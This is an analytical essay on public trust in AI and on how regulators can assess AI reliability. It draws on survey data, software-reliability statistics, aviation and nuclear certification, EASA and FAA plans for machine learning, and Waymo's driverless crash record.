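Knowles and Richards use "AI-as-an-institution" to mean the rules and the resources for enforcing them, not the companies that make AI. They argue that a company can't fix public distrust by behaving well, because people would then depend on its goodwill. They also think the public has to see the institution's representatives doing their work. A regulator builds trust by announcing that it has found and withdrawn a harmful system. Companies erode trust by certifying themselves under many competing schemes, and even by explaining to the public how a model works, since this implies that people ought to check it themselves.

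The first step of the argument is less true than it was. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of people said they intentionally used AI on a regular basis, which the team defined as at least every few months. Chatbot users have direct experience of the system and can stop using it. But the argument still holds for job applicants whose CVs are ranked by software and for borrowers with credit scores, and the AI Act treats these uses as high-risk.

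If people cannot judge AI systems, they may be no better at judging auditors. A government could publicise a few penalties and issue impressive-looking certificates, and the public might trust AI more without being any safer. Knowles and Richards partly address this by calling for checks on regulators and for lawsuits brought by the public. They also believe that trying to earn trust forces an organisation to become more trustworthy. That seems optimistic, at least where looking trustworthy is easier than being trustworthy.

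### High trust where the rules are weak

Gillespie and colleagues' results for individual countries do not show that public trust is highest where visible rules and enforcement are strongest, as we would expect if trust depended on them.

| Country | Willing to trust AI | Think current rules and safeguards adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | 70% |
| India | 76% | 73% |
| Egypt | 71% | 67% |
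| China | 68% | 69% |
| Japan | 28% | 23% |
| Finland | 25% | 23% |

Neither Nigeria nor India had a general AI law at the time of the survey. The EU's AI Act was in force in Finland, but its first provisions did not apply until a few weeks after the survey ended. In India and Egypt, most people said there was too much AI regulation.

The two columns are correlated, so belief that the rules are adequate is associated with trust. But Knowles and Richards expect that belief to come from seeing the rules work, which is hard to reconcile with the results in countries that had few rules. China fits their account better. It has binding rules on generative AI, and 49% of people there knew of some law or policy on AI, the highest share in the survey. In the Czech Republic, which is under the AI Act, the figure was 5%.

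Other explanations seem at least as good for the high-trust countries. In emerging economies, 82% of people said they had experienced or observed benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced ones. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may be more useful where, for example, doctors are scarce. The survey method may also explain part of the difference. An online survey misses people without internet access, and Nigeria has far more of them than Finland. Gillespie and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents in three countries tended to be more urban than the population. People with high incomes were about twice as likely to trust AI as people with low incomes, so a sample that included too many high earners would overstate trust.

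The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has found that individuals who trust their government tend to be more positive about AI, but countries with high trust in public institutions are not necessarily more positive about it. This suggests that some people are more trusting in general, of both governments and AI. If so, increasing trust in a government would not necessarily increase trust in AI.

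Trust in a regulator also depends on more than its record on AI. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reported that 81% of people in Singapore trusted their own government to regulate AI, compared with 31% in the United States, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reported that a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The EU had the most extensive AI law of the three, which fits the institutional argument. But in a Pew survey of 37 countries a year later, people in Pakistan, Malaysia and several other countries trusted China more than the United States, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Few of them can have compared the two countries' AI laws, so their general opinion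 of China probably explains more of that trust.

The institutional argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. People who believe someone competent is in charge tend to trust AI, but they may hold that belief for reasons unrelated to any rule or its enforcement.

### Experiments and hypothetical safeguards

The Melbourne survey included an experiment, which can isolate the effect of a single factor in a way these comparisons cannot. The team randomly assigned each person to answer questions about one of four uses of AI, with roughly 12,000 people per use. Of those assigned health care, 52% were willing to trust the AI, compared with 45% for AI in general, 44% for generative AI, and 42% for AI that informs decisions on hiring and promotion.

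Respondents were randomly assigned to answer about one use, so differences between the respondents can't explain the ten-point gap between health care and hiring. The gap could still be due to differences between the uses. Patients may expect a direct benefit from better diagnosis, and people generally trust doctors, as Gillespie and colleagues point out. Separating these explanations would take a further experiment in which different organisations use the same system.

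For labels, laws and other safeguards, the survey asked people to predict their own reactions. They said whether they would be more willing to trust an AI system if a given safeguard were in place:

| Safeguard | Would be more willing to trust |
|---|---|
| A right to opt out of having one's data used | 86% |
| Monitoring of accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Human power to correct, override or challenge the output | 84% |
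| Laws, regulations or policies on responsible use | 84% |
| Adherence to international AI standards | 83% |
| Clarity about who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| Assurance by an independent third party | 74% |

The survey answers are too close together to show much about which safeguard matters most. Each safeguard sounds reassuring, requires no sacrifice from the respondent, and is assumed to work. The answers also don't predict how trust would change, because a new law could raise trust only among people who hear about it, and most respondents knew of no AI law.

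The lowest figure is for an outside audit, which is the safeguard Knowles and Richards rely on most and one of the harder ones to fake. People may not know who the auditor would be, or may suspect that the company pays it. Familiarity seems to help. The Carnegie Council article cites a British survey in which 82% of people felt more protected when they had heard of the regulator. But people who follow public affairs may differ from those who don't, so the figure does not show that naming the regulator would have the same effect on everyone.

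Researchers could measure how much a certification label raises trust by showing the same system to two random groups, with the label visible to only one, and comparing how much each group relies on the system. A regulator also needs to know whether the trust is warranted, so the researchers would have to vary the system's quality as well, as Jacovi and colleagues propose. If the label raised reliance by ten points for both a good system and a bad one, people would be trusting the label, and it would protect them only if the certifier reliably withheld it from bad systems. The same design would work for a published accuracy figure, an announced law or a named responsible body.

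### What people say and what they do

People who say they distrust AI often use it anyway. Ipsos (2026) reported that a majority of people in Germany used AI but did not trust it. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67% while trust declined. Among employees who never used AI at work, 12% gave distrust as a reason, while 58% said that AI was not useful or necessary for their job.

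People who trust AI tend to use it more often, with a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. But a worker may also use a tool because a manager expects it or because colleagues are faster with it. Nearly half of employees said they worried about being left behind if they did not use AI.

Some of this use is careless. Among employees who use AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, including 24% who said they did so "rarely" and 42% who did so sometimes or more often. Also, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, again counting those who did so rarely. These figures are self-reported, and Gillespie and colleagues think embarrassment may have led some people to understate the problem.

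People can tell a pollster that they are unwilling to trust AI and still paste its answers into a report unread, which in practice means accepting the risk that the answers are wrong. Low trust in surveys therefore doesn't guarantee that people are being careful. A regulator that wants to know how much the public depends on a system would learn more from records of how often users override or correct it.

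### Which mismatch a regulator should correct

People may refuse to trust a system that deserves it, or trust one that does not, as passengers trusted the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed.

Unwarranted distrust and unwarranted trust can both do serious harm. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with cancer, doctors alone would detect 80 cases. If an AI system would detect 90 but half the patients refuse it, the expected number detected is 85, and five cancers go unnoticed because of unwarranted distrust. If the system would detect only 70 and every patient accepts it, ten go unnoticed because of unwarranted trust. With other numbers, distrust could easily do more harm than trust.

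The case for dealing with unwarranted trust before unwarranted distrust rests on what a regulator can do. It can refuse to approve a bad system, restrict its use or order its withdrawal, which protects patients even if they still trust the system. It has no comparable power over people who distrust a good one. It could campaign to persuade them, but it would then be promoting a product it is supposed to judge. The Carnegie Council article, which draws on research into trust in technology governance, warns that people are most likely to lose trust in regulators who seem mainly concerned with removing obstacles to new technology.

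If Knowles and Richards are right that many people cannot refuse the AI systems that affect them, a regulator can't assume that distrust will keep the public away from a bad system. Nor can it treat the level of public trust as evidence of how good a system is.

A regulator should still address unwarranted distrust. It can approve a good system promptly, publish the evidence for its decision and correct false claims about the risks. Doctors would then have better reason to recommend the cancer detector, and some patients would probably follow their advice. The regulator should also publish unfavourable evidence, even though trust will fall.

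## Reliability: what testing can show before release

Engineers express reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. An inspector can establish modest levels of it by running the system and counting the failures. Aircraft and nuclear reactors need far higher levels, which no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate. Aviation regulators approve new aircraft anyway, and their predictions of reliability have mostly come true, but those predictions depend on conditions that AI models largely fail to meet.

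### Reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a system gets right. We can use it to judge reliability only if we also know how long the system has to keep working. If a model gets 99.9% of questions right, a person who asks it three questions a day will get about one wrong answer a year. But a software agent with the same accuracy at each step will finish only about 37% of its tasks if each task requires 1,000 correct steps in a row, with no chance to correct a mistake.

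Robustness is how well a system works when conditions change, for example when fog obscures a camera's view. A system that is highly reliable under its stated conditions can still be useless outside them.

Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm. A reactor that shuts down at every small disturbance may be very safe, but it is an unreliable source of electricity. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so aviation regulators treat safety largely as a matter of reliability. Even in aviation, though, reliable software can be unsafe. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under DO-178, the aviation industry's software standard. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are consistent with this, because the flight-control software followed a dangerous specification when it pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

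### How much testing a failure rate requires

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r failures per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−rT), a model that two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), also use. To show that the true rate is below r, a tester must run the system for so long that one failing at rate r would probably have failed by then. For 95% confidence, such a system must have at most a 5% chance of getting through the test:

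e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

The tester therefore needs about 3/r hours without a single failure. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 4.7/r hours.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running nonstop | 1,000 units in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
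| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Aviation needs the failure rate in the last row of the table. *The Aviation Paradox*, by the sociologist John Downer (2017), explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires each safety-critical system on an airliner to average more than a billion flight-hours between failures. Downer puts the necessary test at over 114,000 years, the time one unit would take to run for a billion hours. Even that is too short for 95% confidence, because a system that failed once per billion hours on average would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure.

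The same rule shows how little a small pilot can establish. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the Utah chatbot's first 250 patients, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.2% of renewals were dangerous. If they found none in another 1,000 cases, the limit would fall to about 0.24%, or roughly one in 400.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can often test much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, even an extreme reliability target takes only about 16 months to demonstrate. They set this case aside because flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, but a prescription chatbot is closer to the system that receives one a day. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 renewals are dangerous, its developer would need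 30,000 test cases, which computers could run overnight. Somebody would still have to judge every answer, though, and the calculation would no longer hold if they missed one dangerous renewal in ten.

The test cases also have to resemble real use, a difficulty that Downer calls "the problem of relevance". Aviation engineers test engines by firing birds into them from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, and specialists still argue about the species, the number of birds and their speed. These doubts matter little if an engineer claims only that an engine will survive most bird strikes, but they are a serious problem for a claim of one failure in a billion hours, because even a 1% chance that the tests missed something important is far larger than the claimed failure rate.

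### Redundancy and shared failures

Engineers claim more than tests can show by building in redundancy, which means including spare parts that can take over when others fail. An airliner has more engines than it needs to stay in the air. If each of two parts fails once in 100,000 flights, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight with a probability of

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion.

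Testing the pair directly to that level would take 30 billion flights. Testing each part separately takes only about 300,000, and multiplying the two failure rates then gives the rate for the pair.

The trouble is the assumption of independence. Suppose that 1% of each part's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a common design flaw. Both parts now fail together with a probability of about

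0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 10 million.

This is a thousand times worse than the first calculation indicated, although 99% of failures are still independent. Downer notes that Fukushima's safety assessments wrongly assumed the backup generators would fail independently.

A shared failure can easily stay hidden during testing. In an example from Butler and Finelli, separately written versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester who ran them side by side for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure, and might then reasonably but wrongly conclude that the versions failed independently.

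Independence is often a fair assumption for physical wear, because engineers can give each unit its own housing and power supply. It is less fair for design mistakes, because people tend to go wrong in the same places. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some researchers disputed the credibility of such experiments, but others repeated the result, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call the independence assumption unrealistic in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*. It is probably even less realistic for two language models, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

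### The limits of prediction and the Bayesian replies

Butler and Finelli also considered whether a tester could fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. They examined one program whose failures had become rarer as its programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the reliability that flight control needs, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either lower their reliability targets or give up on proving by experiment that software meets them, though they liked neither option.

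Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, published a similar argument the same year. They objected that aviation's software standard required a tiny probability of failure but, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted other, insufficient evidence. They thought a regulator should admit its limited confidence in such a system, reject it, or openly set a less demanding target, at least for the early years of service. The last option makes the decision a political one about acceptable risk.

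In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their earlier message still held. They said the limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and denied having set a universal one at 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though many people who cite them suppose they did. They were discouraged that requirements had become stricter without better ways to check them. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, while the proposed design for a newer British reactor called for 10⁻⁹. Some engineers they respected opposed putting any probability on design faults, calling it a waste of effort and a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini replied that these engineers still had to argue that their preferred methods made accidents less likely, which is itself a claim about probability.

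Bayesian statistics partly overcomes the limits of testing by letting an assessor combine test results with prior evidence, such as how carefully engineers built the software. For simple, well-made software, that evidence may support some confidence that it contains no dangerous faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the idea to the Airbus A320 family, which had made over 62 million flights by then, compared with perhaps about 1,000 test flights before certification. At first, a regulator needs confidence only in a short period, such as the first six months with a small fleet, rather than in the aircraft type's whole life. If that period goes well, the record supports another six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

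As a rough example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the software has no dangerous fault, and it then completes 1,000 test flights without failure. If all the flights are alike and independent, the chance that the next 1,000 will also go well is at least 97%, however bad the software might be if the assessor is wrong. For the next 100,000 flights, the minimum is only about 90.5%. Once those flights have gone well, the minimum for another 100,000 rises to 97%, but that evidence comes from flights that carried passengers. A 3% chance of disaster would still be unacceptable for an airliner, so a real assessor would have to start out much surer than 90%.

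*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that, under this method, a long run without failures may do little for a cautious assessor's confidence unless the assessor has evidence to rule out pessimistic explanations, such as that the tests were too much alike. It helps if there is a real possibility that the system has no faults, as there might be with a few hundred lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system. A general-purpose language model makes some mistakes in ordinary use, so nobody believes it is free of faults, and its assessor cannot use the most helpful assumption in the Bayesian argument.

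### Downer's aviation paradox

If these arguments are right, nobody should be able to predict the reliability of a new airliner to one failure in a billion hours. Yet airlines have flown thousands of copies of many approved models almost continuously for years. These service records are long enough to check the predictions, and they mostly match. Downer calls this the aviation paradox.

Downer's explanation is that regulators base their predictions on how earlier aircraft have performed, although their paperwork suggests that they rely on tests and calculations. They satisfy themselves that the changes in a new model will do no harm, then assume it will be about as reliable as the old ones. He says this works for airliners because of three features of the industry.

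Airliner designs change slowly. Manufacturers have refined the same basic airframe for almost 70 years. Fly-by-wire controls, which replace mechanical links with electronic signals, and composite materials both promised large savings in weight and fuel. Even so, manufacturers waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades.

Airlines fly large numbers of nearly identical aircraft, so their service records are vast. Rare faults have time to appear, and past performance provides some useful statistical evidence about the next model.

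The industry also investigates its accidents, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years, and changes its designs in response. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that pressure tests had failed to reveal stress building up at the corners of the rectangular windows, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

These features support one another. Lessons from accidents are often so specific that they apply only while the rest of the design stays the same, and rare faults appear only over many hours of flight. A regulator needs only the stable design and the long record to predict reliability, though it was investigation that made airliners so reliable.

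*From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) criticizes the theory, pointing out that most writers in the industry attribute its safety to compliance, certification and redundancy. The two explanations may overlap, since certification could keep designs stable by making manufacturers justify every change to a regulator. But if Downer is even partly right, another industry can't get aviation's results simply by copying its certification process.

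### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Concorde is Downer's test case within aviation. Its cruising speed, more than twice that of today's airliners, required new wings, new landing gear, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that moved to let pilots see the runway. Only 14 entered service. In 27 years they made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, near Paris in 2000. Downer calculates from this record that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners, and argues that regulators were wrong to approve it.

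A single crash is weak evidence for that. By the usual statistical method, one crash in 50,000 flights is compatible with a true rate from about one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. The case better supports the more modest conclusion that even after 27 years, Concorde had not flown enough for anyone to say how reliable it was.

Nuclear reactors have the same problem on a larger scale. Downer estimates that even if all of the roughly 400 reactors operating in 2011 had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be a tenth of what regulators would need to confirm the reliability they require. Designs also vary widely, and builders adapt each plant to local conditions such as earthquake and flood risk. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how little those designs had in common with reactors elsewhere. If they were right, a good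 record at one plant is also weak evidence about the others. Nuclear regulators therefore have to predict reliability from tests and models, which, according to Downer, aviation regulators only appear to do.

Nuclear engineers would answer that they can estimate the risk of a meltdown by counting the failures that lead to one. In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts start with an event such as a loss of outside power and trace each way it could lead to a damaged core. They estimate how often each step fails, multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the results. Meltdowns are rare, but pumps, valves and diesel generators fail often enough to provide good data. Analysts also include separate terms for causes that could make several parts fail at once, so they don't simply assume that failures are independent. Regulators use the results alongside safety margins and containment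 buildings, which should limit the damage if the analysts are wrong.

The method has proved useful for finding weaknesses. The first large American study, WASH-1400 (1975), drew attention to small coolant leaks and operators' mistakes, both of which were central to the Three Mile Island accident four years later. The method's estimates of total risk are much harder to defend. WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per year for each reactor. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and five cores had melted, or about one every 3,000 reactor-years. The comparison has fair objections against it, since WASH-1400 studied American plants, Chernobyl was a Soviet design, and a single tsunami caused three of the five melts. But if each accident is treated as a special case, no record could ever show that the estimate was wrong. Such estimates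 also leave out any path to an accident that nobody has thought of.

Downer advises planning for accidents as well as estimating their likelihood. He argues that WASH-1400 led American officials to stop studying the consequences of a major meltdown, and that evacuation plans still assume small leaks. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by treating a low estimated failure rate as a reason not to prepare for failure.

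### Which of the conditions AI models meet

AI models come closest to meeting the condition on service records. A popular chatbot may handle more requests in a day than Concorde made flights in its lifetime. But a flight is much like other flights, while people use the same chatbot to write poems, check contracts and ask about chest pain. A billion good answers about recipes say little about its reliability on drug interactions. Failures are also harder to count. Everyone notices a crashed aircraft, but a user who follows bad advice may never find out that it was bad. (Driving systems are easier to judge, since they do one job and their crashes are visible, and medical device makers have to report injuries.)

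Developers replace or update AI models every few months, and each round of training can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. Hayes and Skogstad interviewed ten experts in aviation safety or AI. One said an aircraft maker might spend five years on a component and then leave it alone unless something went badly wrong. That expert worried that new versions of AI software would arrive before anyone had assessed how the last one performed. Another said of machine learning, "Every time you train and fine-tune you've got the potential to create hazards".

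Some evidence carries over from one version or setting to the next, but perhaps not much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) models an autonomous vehicle that moves to new operating conditions. With the paper's assumed values, 1,000 failure-free scenarios under the old conditions replace only about 120 under the new ones. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example in which an assessor is 80% confident that a new version is safer than the old one, but must still require as much road testing of the new version as the old one had already passed.

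A language model's failures depend heavily on its training, which changes with each version. This weakens any comparison developers might draw between airliners that share an airframe and language models, most of which share a basic architecture that has changed little in years. It would be better to freeze a version and keep it in service for years for a particular use, such as reading one type of scan. Developers would give up some improvements, as airliner makers did when they waited for composites.

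Developers can record every input and output, which is more than accident investigators usually get, but they find it harder to say why a model failed. One of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees thought it was "almost impossible to backtrack" from an AI failure to its cause. Without a cause, a developer can retrain the model until that failure disappears, but can't identify a specific flaw for the whole industry to avoid, as investigators did with the Comet's windows. Several interviewees also worried about rare emergencies, because nearly all flight data comes from normal operations. One overstated the problem by saying that machine learning turns everything into general rules and loses special cases. Large networks can memorise individual examples, but not an emergency that nobody has recorded.

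A narrow, frozen model that is used for one task and monitored closely could in time meet all three conditions reasonably well. A general-purpose model that is constantly revised meets only part of one. A regulator could still test it for modest reliability on a particular task, such as fewer than one dangerous error in 1,000 cases, but should be very sceptical of anyone who claims one in a billion.

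### How aviation authorities propose to certify machine learning

Aviation authorities are now deciding how much machine learning to allow in aviation. According to Hayes and Skogstad, Europe and the United States currently allow AI only in functions that are not critical to safety, and do not let any system learn during a flight. An airline can collect data in the air, but the software can use it only after further development and a new certification.

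Conventional certification traces each requirement to the code that implements it, but a neural network's behaviour comes from training data and millions of numerical weights, so an inspector has no line of code to check. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning acknowledges that assurance for such systems cannot rely on traditional methods. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, found that it was still uncertain how to certify them with confidence.

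The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards formal rules. It sorts AI into three levels: Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems decide and act on their own, in some cases without a person being able to override them. In November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). It addresses assurance of the AI itself, human factors and ethics.

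None of this is final. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, the journalist Matt Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June EASA also extended its technical guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA's timetable is slow by the AI industry's standards. Weitering reported in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) that the agency expected fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

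The FAA has set out principles for assuring the safety of AI, but no dates. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) requires that AI be shown to be safe before use. As Airways summarises it, the roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It also favours introducing AI gradually, so that assurance methods can develop with experience. In Downer's terms, the FAA is trying to preserve slow change and build a service record before it allows more critical uses.

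Both authorities will need technical standards that specify what evidence is enough. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on these since 2019. In August 2025 it aimed to publish its machine learning guidelines in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026. The standard is unlikely to rest on a single technique. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review which found that formal verification, monitoring during operation and limits built into the design each meet only some certification objectives.

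One of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees suggested constraining the AI's outputs to expected limits. A simple conventional program could do this by checking each output and blocking the dangerous ones. Littlewood and Strigini see promise in pairs like this, in which one part is simple enough that it might have no faults. Suppose tests show that the model fails in at most 1 case in 10,000, and an assessor is 99.9% sure that the checker has no faults. If the model's failures have no bearing on whether the checker has faults, the chance of a dangerous output getting through is at most about 1 in 10 million. The assessor doesn't have to assume that the two fail independently, an assumption that is often wrong.

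A simple program can block an AI system's dangerous outputs only if someone can define what makes an output dangerous. For an aircraft's controls, engineers can often do this by setting limits on speed, angle and altitude. A chatbot's developer could block doses above a fixed maximum, but no simple program can tell whether a patient's old prescription has become unsafe.

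## Reliability in service: driving systems and medical devices

Regulators have allowed driverless taxis and AI medical software onto the market before anyone could prove how reliable they were, so regulators have learned about the rarer failures from cars and devices already in use.

### How far a driverless car must drive to prove itself

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of test driving would show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same reasoning used to calculate testing times for aircraft parts, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5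 years to cover that distance.

That is the best case, and one death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to wait for about 96 deaths. At the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take 400 years.

Less serious harm is much easier to measure. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could be shown to match that standard after about 4 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before release could not establish safety in terms of deaths, and that governments would need rules designed to change with the technology.

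At the time of RAND's study, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. By June 2026 the project's successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly RAND's figure, but it does not establish how Waymo's death rate compares with the national one, because RAND's figure applies only to a record with no deaths and the national rate it uses includes freeways, where Waymo has driven little. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths.

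### Waymo's crash record

The evidence on less severe crashes is now strong. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). The interval is wide because so few of these crashes occurred. The researchers work for Waymo, but they used crash reports that the company must file with the federal government.

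An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It is a preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Driverless car companies report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers often report nothing, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They decided that 78% would not have been reported. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles.

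Insurance claims are a third way to compare. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo.

| Study | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Difference for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Police-reported crashes in the same areas | 85% fewer crashes with serious injury or death (39% to 99%) |
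| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, without freeways | 68% fewer crashes that people would report (60% to 75%) |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims for all drivers | 88% fewer property damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Waymo's public data | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for location | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

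Waymo's latest figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. If we treat the human rate as exactly known, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. The interval is much narrower than in the 2025 paper because the cars have driven further.

The estimated benefit still depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most and adds an estimate for unreported injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues do neither, and they count a wider urban area. Waymo therefore reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, whereas the reduction is 76% based on the IIHS figures. For all crashes serious enough to report to the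 police, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% there. In Austin they found a rate 3% higher than human drivers', but based on only two crashes.

Empty cars may also account for some of the reduction in injuries, since about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had no one in them when they crashed. They can't account for all of it, because airbag deployments have also fallen sharply, and airbags deploy in empty Waymo cars too. The average human driver is also not a very demanding standard. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" than people who may be drunk, drowsy or distracted.

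Nobody can do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors, because federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes detailed mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the types of crash that driverless cars and humans have, and its results agree with Waymo's on crashes at intersections. But this method doesn't measure how often cars crash, so a company whose cars crashed ten times as often in the same ways would get the same result. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring operators to report mileage by month and location, which is probably among the cheapest ways to give regulators this much information.

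### What California and the UN rules examine

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which allows public use. It can suspend any of these permits immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. Under the rules in force in 2023, an applicant for deployment certified that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe. Companies that want to carry paying passengers also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked the commission to make companies meet safety requirements before they expanded in the city.

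A United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026. The rules have two versions because countries belong to different treaties. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives those countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the other version takes effect only through each country's own lawmaking.

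Both versions examine the manufacturer as much as the car. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists the main requirements:

- The manufacturer must run a safety management system, open to audit, from development until after the cars are on the road.
- It must show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible.
- It must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
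- It must monitor the cars in service and report significant incidents.

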